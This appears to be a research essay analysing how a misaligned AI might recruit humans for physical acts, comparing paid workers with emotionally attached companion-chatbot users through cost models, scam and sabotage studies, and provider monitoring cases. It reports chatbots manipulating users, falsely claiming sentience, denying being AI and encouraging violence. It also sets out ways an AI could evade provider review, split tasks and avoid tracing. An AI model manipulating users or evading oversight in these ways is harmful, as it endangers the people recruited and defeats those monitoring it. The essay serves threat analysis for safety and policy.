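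*More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (ICCT, 2026), an update by the same two organisations, raises the totals to 151 incidents and 172 people. About half of these people travelled to the target country for the job, and most of those who travelled received only a few hundred euros. Russian-backed Telegram channels offered people in Britain £2,500 for burning a police vehicle.

Recruiters also don't always pay what they promise. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car but not the €10,000 he had been promised, and RUSI mentions several saboteurs who got nothing. Something similar may happen on RentAHuman, where 35 of the 37 offers with the status "completed" had no recorded worker. A recruiter who never needs the same helper twice can save the wage by cheating, at least until people hear about it. An AI system could do the same, so it could get unpaid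 work from people who feel no attachment or belief.

These prices come from cases that investigators solved, and saboteurs skilled enough to avoid arrest may have charged more. Still, they show that a recruiter can find people online who will commit arson for an amount that an AI with a modest income could afford. Many of the youngest recruits didn't know who their real employer was, so working for an AI might have made little difference to them.

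In the sabotage cases, ICCT found a clear pro-Kremlin stance in 26 of the 172 people. Most of these believers still accepted payment, often several thousand euros, which was more than most other recruits got, probably because they were willing to carry out more ambitious attacks. One group, led by Dylan Earl, burned down a London warehouse that held equipment for Ukraine. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a believer needs a smaller bonus than an indifferent worker for the same job. These cases don't contradict the model, because the believers were doing harder jobs, but they are a reason not to assume that *w* is zero for anybody with a cause.

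A former Polish intelligence officer told RUSI that money is the main motive in about 95% of recruitment cases in Poland. That partly reflects who was recruiting, since Russia has plenty of money but few admirers there. A companion chatbot may have many admirers and no way to pay them. Recruiters can also appeal to both money and belief. After one arson attempt failed, Russian handlers went to a white supremacist Telegram group, offered a reward for a second attempt, and falsely claimed that people of colour lived in the house.

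### Adding up the other costs

To compare hired and persuaded people, we need to count everything that an AI spends, or risks, to get one act done. A simple formula for the expected cost is

cost per completed act = ((*a* + *dL*)/*r* + *w*)/*q*

Approaching one person costs *a*. The person has a chance *d* of reporting the approach, which would cost the AI *L*, for instance in lost accounts or servers, so each approach costs *a* + *dL* on average. If a share *r* of people agree, the AI has to approach 1/*r* people to get one agreement, and it then pays that person the wage *w*. Only a share *q* of those who agree complete the act, so the AI needs 1/*q* agreements for each completed act.

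In the example below, the $25 wage is the RentAHuman median. All the other inputs are invented only to show how the formula behaves.

| | Hired | Persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of approaching one person (*a*) | $1 | $5 |
| Chance that the person reports it (*d*) | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Loss from a report (*L*) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Share who agree (*r*) | 50% | 0.1% |
| Wage (*w*) | $25 | $0 |
| Share of those who then finish (*q*) | 80% | 30% |
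| People approached per completed act | 2.5 | 3,333 |
| Spending on approaches | $2.50 | $16,667 |
| Expected loss from reports | $250 | $3,333 |
| Spending on wages | $31.25 | $0 |
| **Cost per completed act** | **about $284** | **$20,000** |

With these numbers, the unpaid helper costs about seventy times as much as the paid one. Wages are only 11% of the cost of hiring, so avoiding them saves very little. The AI could raise the wage to almost $15,800 before hiring became as expensive as persuasion.

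Persuading people costs so much because hardly anyone agrees. Even if persuaded people never reported anything, the AI would still spend $16,667 on approaching people for each completed act. If 10% of them agreed instead of 0.1%, the total would fall to $200, less than hiring costs. Persuading and hiring cost the same when about 7% agree. Nobody has measured the agreement rate for a real errand, and experiments on whether people do what a chatbot asks are only indirect evidence.

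A low agreement rate also cancels much of the benefit of loyalty. In the example, each persuaded person is a hundred times less likely to report the AI than a hired one, but the AI has to ask over 1,300 times as many people. The chance of at least one report for each completed act is therefore about 3% with persuaded people and 0.25% with hired ones. If a single report would end the operation, these percentages matter more to the AI than the average cost.

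The example favors hiring by assuming that 50% of the people who see the request agree to it. On RentAHuman, only about 5% of views led to an application, although some of those were presumably repeat views. At a 5% agreement rate, hiring would cost about $2,556, because ten times as many people would see the request and could report it. That is still about an eighth of the cost of persuasion.

Wages make up more of the cost when the AI has nothing to hide. If a stranger reported a Pepsi delivery, there would be no $100,000 loss. With *L* at zero, hiring someone costs about $34, nearly all of it wages. But at that price, an AI would have little need to look for someone to do it for free.

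The formula also leaves out time. Forming an attachment is too slow when an AI needs something done the same day. RentAHuman's applicants all came forward within the site's first two weeks or so, while Gavalas drove to Doral about seven weeks after he first tried Gemini's voice mode.

### When users come to the chatbot

The $5 in the example is based on an AI that has to find strangers and win them over one by one. But companion chatbot users arrive on their own, and many pay for the service, as Gavalas did. The company that runs the chatbot also pays for the computing, so an AI that used these conversations for its own ends would get them free. An AI running on its own rented servers would have to pay for the computing itself, though subscriptions might cover it.

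Setting *a* to zero lowers the cost of persuasion from $20,000 to $3,333. That is still almost twelve times the cost of hiring, because the AI still asks thousands of people, each of whom might report it.

An AI gains much more if it can choose whom to ask. After talking to a million people for months, it can make a suspicious request only to the few who seem most devoted and least likely to tell anybody, and the rest will never know that there was anything to report. If 5% of the people it picks agree and the conversations are free, each completed act costs about $67, less than a quarter of the cost of hiring. Persuasion and hiring cost the same when about 1.2% agree.

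So a companion chatbot's main advantage may be the information it has about its users, more than their willingness to work without pay. It is unknown whether a model could pick the right people. Someone may tell a chatbot every night that they would do anything for it and still refuse to carry a parcel. The spiralists are a partial test, since their chatbots got unpaid work from people who had come to them for other reasons. But they were a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and posting on Reddit is a small favour.

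Human recruiters, too, benefit when volunteers come forward. According to ICCT, Earl and some of the other pro-Kremlin saboteurs approached Russian intelligence themselves, so their handlers didn't have to search for them but still paid them.

### When few people would do it for money

Hiring looks cheap in the example partly because half the people agree. For some tasks, hardly anybody would agree at any price the AI could afford. Suppose the AI offers $5,000 and only one person in a thousand accepts, the same rate as for persuaded people. If the other numbers stay the same, a completed act now costs $132,500 with hired people and still $20,000 with persuaded ones. The wage is again a small part of the cost of hiring, about $6,250, and most of the rest comes from the risk of asking a thousand strangers to do something alarming.

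A more alarming task would probably put persuaded people off, but that comparison assumes it wouldn't. A woman who would happily carry a parcel for her chatbot might be horrified if it asked her to set fire to a warehouse, and she might tell someone. If persuaded people became as likely as hired ones to report the request, their cost would rise to $350,000, and hiring would be cheaper again. Which group costs less depends on whether persuaded people would still agree to a frightening request, and especially on whether those who refuse would report it.

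People can be hired to commit crimes. In some of the sabotage cases, they did so for a few hundred euros in a country where they had never lived. Money should work worst when the helper expects to die or is sure to be caught, because he would get little use from it, though his family might. Chail expected to die at Windsor and was motivated by the hope of joining Sarai, which no employer could have matched.

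Money is also a weak incentive for people who already have plenty of it. An engineer with access to an AI company's most valuable models may earn more in a day than many saboteurs were paid to set a fire, and has a career to lose. A bribe would have to be very large, and the offer would give the engineer a reason to call security. If the engineer already believed that the model deserved to be free, the AI might not have to offer anything. But very few engineers have this access, so the AI can't ask thousands of them until one agrees.

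## Whether persuaded people ask fewer questions

The comparison of costs depended on how many people would agree to an AI's request and how many would report it, and nobody has measured either for a real errand. Refusing and reporting are forms of scrutiny, as are asking what a task is for and checking the answer. People usually assume that someone who loves a chatbot does less of all this than a paid courier would. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers have closely studied how people come to trust a partner they know only through text.

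### A week of texting, then a request

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends a stranger online, spends weeks winning their trust, and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could win that trust. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each.

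One partner was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the volunteers believed that both were human. The agent made small typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. The human partners had six hours of training. Both kinds of partner kept the conversation to friendship and followed the same general plan, which the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks.

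Twenty-two people finished the week. In questionnaires at the end, they reported more trust in the AI partner than in the human one (p = 0.007). They also sent the AI 70 to 80% of their messages. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app on the last day, 46% complied with the AI's request and 18% with the human's.

Those percentages represent about ten people who said yes to the AI and four who said yes to the human. The p-value is for the trust scores, not the installations, where the evidence is weaker. If all four people who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, an exact test for paired answers gives a p-value of about 0.03. If even one of the four didn't, the p-value is at least 0.07. The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, so some people may just have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also less practised than real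 scammers.

Some participants suspected at some point that they were talking to an AI, usually because it knew so much. One asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot someone's name, it said it was forgetful, and the participant accepted that. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, which Gressel and colleagues attribute largely to hindsight.

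These people did ask questions, but they asked the partner they doubted, which gave them no protection. In a separate test, the researchers gave three companies' models the agent's instructions and asked each model questions such as "Are you an AI?", repeating every question 20 times. None of the models ever admitted to being an AI.

The experiment is about an AI that passes as a person, whereas the user of a companion chatbot knows it is an AI. Knowing this could make some people warier of doing it a favour, but others might think that a machine has no reason to cheat them.

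### Why installing an app proves little

Installing the app was legal and hurt nobody, and participants didn't need to hide it and could delete the app if they regretted it. They could therefore agree without trusting the partner very much. People have strong reasons to refuse a request to commit a crime, such as conscience and the fear of prison, and the experiment couldn't show whether a week of friendship would outweigh them. More than half of the participants still turned the AI down, even though they also knew they were in a university study and could reasonably expect that nobody would ask them for anything dangerous.

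A small favour could still be the first in a series. In romance-baiting scams, the victim's first investment appears to do well, and the scammers often let them withdraw real money before pressing for larger sums. An AI could likewise start by asking for help with a harmless parcel.

But the way scammers divide their work suggests that asking a victim for large sums is much harder than befriending them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam compounds, most of them trafficked there. Low-level workers find and befriend the victims, then hand them to senior staff, who ask for the large sums. Interviewees said this stage takes improvisation and quick answers to resistance, and that a mistake can waste weeks of work. The syndicates need their most skilled operators at this point, which suggests that friendship alone doesn't stop people from asking questions.

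Scammers also look for people who are lonely, responsive and not very sceptical, and they drop anyone who has persistent doubts. Victims ask few questions partly because the people who ask awkward ones have gone by the time the scammer makes a request.

### Doubts that go back to the chatbot

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and the chatbot was usually GPT-4o in cases where the model could be identified. The researchers had another language model label every message using 28 categories, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and compared a sample of the labels with their own judgements. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic.

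One of the 19, who was discussing whether AI was sentient, brought the chatbot articles and the views of people they knew as evidence against the idea. The chatbot dismissed all of it and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. This person was curious enough to gather evidence, and then asked the chatbot to judge it. Similarly, Gavalas asked Gemini whether they were role-playing, and Chail suggested to Sarai that it loved him only because of its programming.

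It is hard to tell how common such exchanges are. In total, 6,145 chatbot messages were labeled as dismissing counterevidence, or about 3% of chatbot messages for the average user, and 16 of the 19 users received at least five of them. But this label is one of the least reliable. The researchers confirmed no examples among the 20 messages they checked for it, and they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

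In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply that it was sentient. A user looking for reassurance about the relationship was therefore more likely than usual to be told something false about the chatbot.

The logs also contain 82 messages in which users expressed thoughts of violence against others. The chatbot encouraged the violence in the next few messages in 33% of cases and discouraged it in 17%, though one sentence in the paper gives 17% as the share it encouraged. These figures are rough because only two users sent more than four such messages, and when the researchers reviewed ten replies that the labelling model had marked as helping with violence, they agreed with the label on three. In one exchange, a user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend.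 The chatbot suggested that he bring her back first, then take revenge with her beside him.

As with Chail, the violent idea came from the user, so the logs can't show whether people would carry out violence that a chatbot asked for. They do show that a chatbot can fail to object where most friends would, which matters a good deal to somebody who no longer confides in anyone else. All 19 cases had gone badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens to users in general.

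Flattery affects people without delusions too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models and ran experiments with 2,405 people (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, *Science*, March 2026). The models endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did. People who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they trusted the flattering model more. They were judging their own behaviour, not a request from the model, so the result applies most directly to people who already have a plan. An AI trying to get something done might therefore have more success if it let the user think of it first.

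### Couriers for people they had never met

For years, human recruiters have used online relationships to find couriers. In 2013 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) set up Operation Cocoon, which Business Insider describes as a programme for sharing information about suspected drug couriers with the countries they were travelling to. By February 2016, according to ICE's *DHS officials issue warning about scams targeting senior citizens to unknowingly act* (2016), American officials and their foreign partners had intercepted 144 couriers. Their average age was 59, and they were carrying almost 500 kilograms of drugs in total, mostly methamphetamine and cocaine, inside items such as chocolates, picture frames and shampoo bottles. Investigators believed that more than 30 Americans were still in prison abroad.

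Not all of these couriers were in love. ICE mentions promises of an inheritance or a business deal, and *Statement of Alan Scott Brown* (Brown, 2016), an ICE official's testimony to a Senate committee, adds romance. Many of the 144 may have travelled mainly because they expected money. The total also excludes everyone who refused to go and every courier who wasn't caught.

Some elderly people booked their flights even after agents warned them that they were about to carry drugs, and officials in another country later found the drugs. The recruiters had already told them not to believe anyone who claimed to be from law enforcement. Brown describes a bolder tactic from other romance scams. If a victim tells the scammer that the police have been in touch, the scammer replies that he is the police and that they should keep working together. Warnings sometimes worked, though, and agents persuaded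 one 97-year-old to cancel the trip.

In *Testimony of Andy Martin* (2016), Martin told the same committee about his father, a retired pastor from Maine with no criminal record. At about 70, his father met "Joy" on a chat site, and for five years he sent her a few hundred dollars a month. She said she had inherited an estate in South America but needed somebody to fetch the title documents, and he promised to go. In 2015 he married another woman and told Joy their relationship had to end. Joy reminded him of his promise and offered him a significant amount of money. His new wife begged him to stay home.

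He flew to South America and waited more than a week for a lawyer, until a man brought him two sealed packages that felt like books. He accepted the man's assurance that the seals were for protection and that airport security was welcome to open them. Security staff at a European airport did open them and found nearly two kilograms of cocaine. A court sentenced him, at 77, to six years and a day.

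He made the promise out of love, but by the time he left he also wanted to recover the money he had lost, so he was partly a hired intermediary. He did not know what he was carrying, and nothing in his son's account suggests that he would have smuggled cocaine for Joy if she had asked. He did consider whether the packages were safe, and inviting him to inspect them was a clever answer because people would hardly expect it from a smuggler.

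Other victims know that the transfers are criminal. *Laundering Love*, a thesis on romance-scam victims who become money mules (people who move stolen money for criminals), analyses more than 134,000 text messages between three offenders and 22 victims. Three of the victims knowingly helped to launder money but still refused to believe that the relationship was a fraud. The thesis argues that some people would rather break the law than go back to being lonely, and that offenders prepare them by repeating claims of love or of a large inheritance until they seem true.

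Those three victims account for 87% of the messages, or roughly 39,000 each, compared with about 900 for each of the others. Perhaps it takes that much conversation to get someone to knowingly commit a crime, or perhaps people who are already committing crimes with a partner have more to discuss. If the first explanation is right, the need for so much conversation would limit a human scammer far more than a chatbot.

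Three cases out of 22 are far too few to give a rate, and the other 19 may never have faced a clear choice. Larger estimates don't separate the people who knew from those who didn't. Public News Service (2019) reported that the Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation, put the number of American romance-scam victims at perhaps a million and estimated that 20 to 30% of them had acted as money mules in the previous year. CBS News found that prosecutors often struggle to decide how to charge people who began as targets and became accomplices. Such cases seem to be the best evidence that people can stay attached after discovering that a task is illegal. But money mules don't see their victims, so their willingness to move money is weak evidence of whether they would hurt somebody in person.

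### Paid people who don't ask either

All this matters more because many hired people aren't careful. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study commissioned by the UK Home Office, found that trust in the recruiter was the most compelling reason people took part. In its survey, 99 people reported 251 instances of money muling, 80% of them requested by someone they knew, online or offline. People whose recruiter was a friend or partner saw the transfer as a favour and didn't examine it further.

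People who answered fake job advertisements didn't examine the offer either. They concentrated on the details of the role and gave little thought to whether the employer was real. A professional-looking advertisement and a recruitment process reassured them much as friendship reassured the others. This shows that criminals can get people to skip their checks without any personal bond. It doesn't show that friends and fake employers work equally well, because the survey invited only people who had said they might do something like this, and all nine mules the researchers interviewed had acted unknowingly.

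An AI that hires people can also avoid questions by splitting a plan into errands that raise none, as in the criminal schemes Krook describes. A conscientious courier could ask the right question and still get an innocent answer, because the errand is innocent on its own. Asking the other workers wouldn't help much, since they know no more than he does.

The law may also discourage these workers from asking questions. Krook thinks their criminal liability probably depends on what they know, and an AI can't have criminal intent, so an operation split among enough people could end with nobody clearly responsible. A worker who asks what an errand is for and is told the truth can no longer claim ignorance as a defence. Courts in many countries do treat people who deliberately avoid finding out as though they knew, but someone with no reason for suspicion isn't deliberately avoiding the truth.

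To change these incentives, Krook proposes that the workers and the people who direct AI agents should be liable for recklessness and for risks that are common knowledge, even without proof of intent. Hired people would then have a reason to ask who had sent them and why. The same rule would cover a woman who ran an errand for her chatbot, but it would probably affect her less. The knowing mules in *Laundering Love* had already accepted that they were breaking the law.

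### What trust adds to ignorance

A person can fail to question a task because they trust whoever is asking, or because they see nothing wrong with it. The two are useful to an AI for different tasks, though people who argue that attachment removes scrutiny often treat them as the same.

An AI can rely on a helper's ignorance when a task looks lawful until it is finished, such as photographing a building or carrying a sealed box across town. At the prices on RentAHuman, it could have each of these done for about $25, and the helper's attachment would add almost nothing. Strangers also work best when a plan is split into pieces, because they never discuss their tasks with each other. But if the box breaks open and the courier sees a bag of white powder, he is no longer ignorant, and he has no reason to protect a customer he has never met.

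Trust matters most after something like that has gone wrong. A woman carrying the same box for her companion chatbot might ask it about the powder before asking anyone else, and might accept its answer. The couriers who flew after a federal agent had warned them were in much the same position. Attached people would therefore be more useful to an AI when surprises are likely, as on a long journey, or when it needs the same person's help repeatedly and strange details will accumulate.

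Trust is also needed when the task can't be disguised. An employee who copies confidential files for an AI, or lies to a manager about why a server is still running, has to know roughly what they are doing. A small fee or a cover story would do little to persuade such an employee, who would need something like the loyalty of the three money mules who knowingly took part.

Belief in a cause does less to stop people asking questions, at least about purpose, because the purpose is their reason for acting. A campaigner who receives a sealed box will want to know how it helps the campaign. Some spiralists did post encoded messages that they probably couldn't read, but doing so required no sacrifice. Islamic State's recruits knew what they were going to do. A believer may ask what an act will achieve and, once satisfied, ask very little about whether it is right.

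An AI could also combine trust with ignorance, as Joy did. A loving helper who doesn't know what is in the package will do things they would refuse to do knowingly. Ignorance makes the helper easier to persuade but puts the relationship at risk. Jeffreson and colleagues found that people often stopped being mules when a recruiter's behaviour contradicted earlier promises, and that talking to trusted friends or relatives was a crucial step for many of them.

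Friends and relatives may be the greatest obstacle to using attached people, because a favour for an online sweetheart looks stranger to them than a job does. In a 2024 poll that Jeffreson and colleagues cite, 2,233 people in the UK judged whether invented situations were legal. When a woman opened a bank account and moved money for a new employer, 41% recognised that this was illegal, compared with 61% when a man passed on money for somebody he had been getting to know online. The retired pastor's wife and Wongbandue's wife tried to stop them from going, whereas few people would try to stop their husband from making a $25 delivery.

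## Whether persuaded people are harder to trace

The cost argument relies partly on payment records to expose an AI that works through people. An unpaid helper leaves no such records, but someone who grows attached to a chatbot has usually typed a great deal to it, and the company that runs the chatbot usually keeps the conversation. How useful the saved conversation is depends on whether investigators want to stop an act, find the person who did it, or show that an AI system was behind it.

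### What each kind of help leaves behind

If an AI hires a courier through a marketplace to deliver a parcel, the site will have the task offer, the account that posted it, and the courier's photograph of the delivered parcel. A bank or payment company will have a record of the transfer. Some of this information may be public before anyone does the job, as the offers on RentAHuman are.

These records are easy to follow but don't reveal much. An offer of $25 to move a parcel looks like any other delivery job, and the payment shows only whose account the money came from. As with the Pepsi advertisement, it may still be unclear whether a person was behind the offer.

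The woman who carries the parcel for her companion chatbot leaves no offer or payment to trace, but she has eight months of conversation with it, including the messages in which it asked her to fetch the parcel. Gavalas's chats with Gemini over about two months came to about 2,000 printed pages, or more than 30 pages a day, which is more than most people would write to a courier.

Records of hiring are spread among a marketplace, a bank and a worker, so they are unlikely to all disappear at once. A conversation with a chatbot may exist only on the provider's servers and the user's devices, and it can help prevent harm only if someone reads it in time.

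### Flags that changed nothing

Google's systems allegedly put 38 flags related to self-harm and violence on Gavalas's account, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. According to the complaint, as quoted in Fortune (2026), "no human ever intervened". The family's lawyer was more cautious in another Fortune (2026) article, saying it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations had ever reached Google's human reviewers. Either they hadn't, and Google needed a better way of getting flagged conversations to a person, or somebody read them and misjudged the danger.

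A school shooting in Canada shows more clearly where such a process can fail. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had noticed the attacker's conversations about gun violence eight months earlier, though this was not a case of an AI recruiting anyone.

O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described the company's handling of the attacker's accounts in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system detected the first account, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Its system for detecting banned users who return missed the attacker's second account, which the company found only after the attacker's name became public. The attacker used that account until February 2026,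 according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that people who were at the school have sued, alleging that the investigators recommended telling the police and that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says public relations played no part.

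In either version, people at the company read the conversations months before the shooting, so a shortage of reviewers wasn't the problem. The ban may have made things worse, because OpenAI stopped watching an account it knew about and didn't recognise the new one. British Columbia, which has also sued, claims that the company held a name, an email address and internet addresses for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

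The province claims in its lawsuit that one telephone call could have prevented the shooting, Narcity reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. That is possible, but nobody can know. Castanet reports that the police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns. They knew from those visits that somebody there was in trouble, but they didn't know about the conversations.

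### When a company tells the police

OpenAI has changed its rules since it banned the first account. Its *Helping people when they need it most* describes the earlier rules, under which a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm, but it did not report users who might hurt only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. The company also worried about reporting too many people. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company says an unannounced police visit can be distressing.

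By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers can now report a user who hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time, and mental health experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says the company would report the June 2025 account under these rules.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes how automated tools flag conversations, which a trained reviewer then reads in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for a deeper investigation. If the company then sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. OpenAI says it has also improved ChatGPT's ability to recognise warning signs that appear only over a long conversation. That should help with attachment, which can take months to form.

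OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or slightly more than two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The reports could cover most of the dangerous cases or a small fraction of them. The company plans to publish its first regular safety report in early 2027, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

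There seem to be no public figures on how many flagged conversations are waiting for a reviewer, or for how long, but a backlog could easily form. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 200 million users, 200 of whom are planning violence, and the automated tools flag 90% of those 200 and 0.1% of everyone else. That gives 180 correct flags and about 200,000 false ones, so only about one in 1,100 flagged conversations would involve a real planner. At ten minutes each, a hundred full-time reviewers would need about two months to read them all.

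Sending every flag to the police would only move the backlog to them. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the 2024 murders of three girls at a dance class, that it would be impractical to report all the hate speech YouTube removes (LBC, *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*). YouTube has an obvious interest in saying so, and the inquiry's barrister seemed sceptical, but YouTube does remove a large amount of hate speech.

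A larger problem is that these systems mostly look for violence and self-harm, and many useful errands involve neither. A chatbot can ask someone to collect a parcel without mentioning a weapon. Safety filters also missed the romance-baiting conversations that Gressel and colleagues tested, which read like ordinary friendship. OpenAI says its tools analyse "user content and behavior", but if an AI were recruiting someone, the most alarming messages might be the AI's own. A reviewer would see both sides of the conversation, but only after something had flagged it. Provider review could therefore catch a violent mission like the one Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas, but it would probably miss an errand that looks ordinary.

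### When no company holds the log

When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider stores the conversation, flags it or bans the user. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry that people can download such models, remove the safeguards and use them without restriction, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. Head Topics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk* reports that his organisation counted nearly 30,000 free copies of altered models on the sharing site Hugging Face.

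Hadley is concerned about people who already want to attack somebody. An AI that needs to recruit people would get less out of this arrangement. A model on one woman's computer talks only to her, so it has no alternative if she won't carry the parcel. It can't pick the most devoted of a million users, which is what kept the cost of persuasion low in the earlier example.

An AI could avoid monitoring by an AI company by running an open-weight model on rented servers and talking to many people through a messaging app. But the server company would have records of a customer and a payment, so this would leave some of the same kinds of records as hiring people. Each user would probably also have the conversation on their phone.

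Running a model at home also leaves evidence. The model files are usually large, and many chat programs save conversations. A user can delete the conversations, but someone who loves a chatbot may not want to lose months of its messages. Castanet reports that after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, police examined the contents of electronic devices as well as the attacker's online activity. They would search devices whether or not a company had a log.

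Most physical acts also require some preparation outside the conversation. Chail bought a crossbow, searched for the royal family's Christmas plans, booked a train and kept a journal that mentioned Sarai. Investigators would still have had that evidence if he had used a private model and deleted every message. An errand that needs no purchase or travel leaves much less evidence, and the best remaining source may be a husband or sister who noticed a change in the person.

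### Telling someone beforehand

Many people who plan violence reveal it to somebody else first. Threat-assessment researchers, who study how to recognise such people before they act, call this *leakage*. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert examined 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe. In about 64% of cases, the person had told family or friends of their intention to do something connected with terrorism.

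That figure is high for people who mostly acted alone, but it probably overstates how often leakage happens. The 119 include people the police caught before they could attack, some of whom may have been caught because they talked. The sample leaves out those who told nobody and then gave up. Telling a friend also prevents an attack only if the friend believes it and reports it.

A persuaded person may also tell others too late, as Chail did when he sent a video to his sister and others minutes before his arrest. Or the listener may approve of the plan. According to Mother Jones, US prosecutors allege that the Tumbler Ridge attacker discussed the plans every day on Discord, a messaging platform, with a person in Washington state who offered advice and money. That person has pleaded not guilty to conspiracy.

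A companion chatbot could reduce leakage if the user tells it about the plan instead of telling a friend. Chail wrote that he was lying to almost everyone except Sarai. Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father, who later found the chats, was a foreign intelligence asset. That would have given Gavalas a reason not to confide in him. If a company runs the chatbot, a reviewer might still read about the plan, but with a private model, nobody else may ever learn of it.

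Believers who recruit in public are easier to notice, as the spiralists were on Reddit. A group planning something illegal would be more careful, but each new member might tell a relative about it.

Whether a persuaded person is harder to stop than a hired one depends largely on the task. A persuaded person planning violence may discuss it with a chatbot for weeks while relatives see them change, which gives others more chances to step in than a paid job advertised one day and finished the next. For a harmless-looking errand, the persuaded person is probably harder to stop, because there is no public offer and nothing that a safety system would flag. However, few people would spot a hired courier's errand in time either.

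### Finding the person afterwards

Attackers are often identified because they are at the scene. Chail surrendered to a police officer, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker died inside the school, so payment records would not have helped identify either one.

Hiring records matter more when nobody sees who carried out the task. If a hired courier leaves a parcel, investigators who find the task offer can ask the marketplace for the courier's name. If an attached helper leaves it, they have to rely on cameras, phone records and witnesses, as they would with any other unpaid accomplice. The chat log would identify the helper, but investigators don't yet know whose log to request. A provider could search every user's conversations for the delivery address, but many people would object, and a court might too.

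Once investigators have a suspect, they can often get the suspect's conversations with a chatbot. Governments asked OpenAI for the content of users' conversations 75 times between July and December 2025, and the company disclosed data in 62 of those cases, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 such requests for the following six months. These figures cover every kind of investigation, and most of the requests probably have nothing to do with attachment to a chatbot.

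Hiring is also riskier for an AI that uses many people, because if it pays them from one account, an arrest can lead investigators to that account and then to everyone else it paid. Attached helpers don't know each other and aren't linked by payments, so arresting one wouldn't reveal the others unless the AI's provider looked for similar requests in other conversations. Believers fall in between, since they are unpaid but often know each other. Persuaded people are therefore harder to identify than hired ones when the act attracts little attention, and the difference grows with the number of separate helpers.

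### Showing that an AI was involved

Persuasion leaves better evidence of the AI's part than hiring does. A hired courier may honestly believe that the customer was human, and the account's owner can claim to have believed the same about the courier's next job. An attached helper usually knows which chatbot made the request, and the chat log contains the chatbot's exact words. The log also shows who first suggested the act, which distinguishes Chail's case from what the complaint alleges about Gavalas.

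Someone still has to obtain the chat log, as Gavalas's father did. After the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI gave the attacker's chats to the federal police but refused to show them to the province, which is now asking a US court to order their release. To protect the chatbot, a devoted helper might also refuse to explain the conversation or delete it. If the model ran on the helper's own computer, there may be no other copy.

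Even a complete log may not show whose purpose the act served. Investigators would also need the system's instructions, which its users normally don't see.

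## Whether persuaded people are reliable and numerous enough

An unpaid helper who asks few questions and leaves no payment record is useful to an AI only if they live in the right place and finish what they start. Nobody has counted the people who would help an AI this way, but psychiatrists have begun to count patients whose psychosis involved a chatbot.

### Twenty-eight patients in Nashville

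Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched the hospital's records after noticing more patients arriving with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 7 October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care at the centre between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no chatbot use recorded in their notes.

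The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the method. The team searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", discarded irrelevant records, and had three people read the remaining notes and decide what part the chatbot had played. Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026) gives the full breakdown:

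- In 18 patients the chatbot was an amplifier, which reinforced ideas that were already distorted.
- In six it was the object of the delusion.
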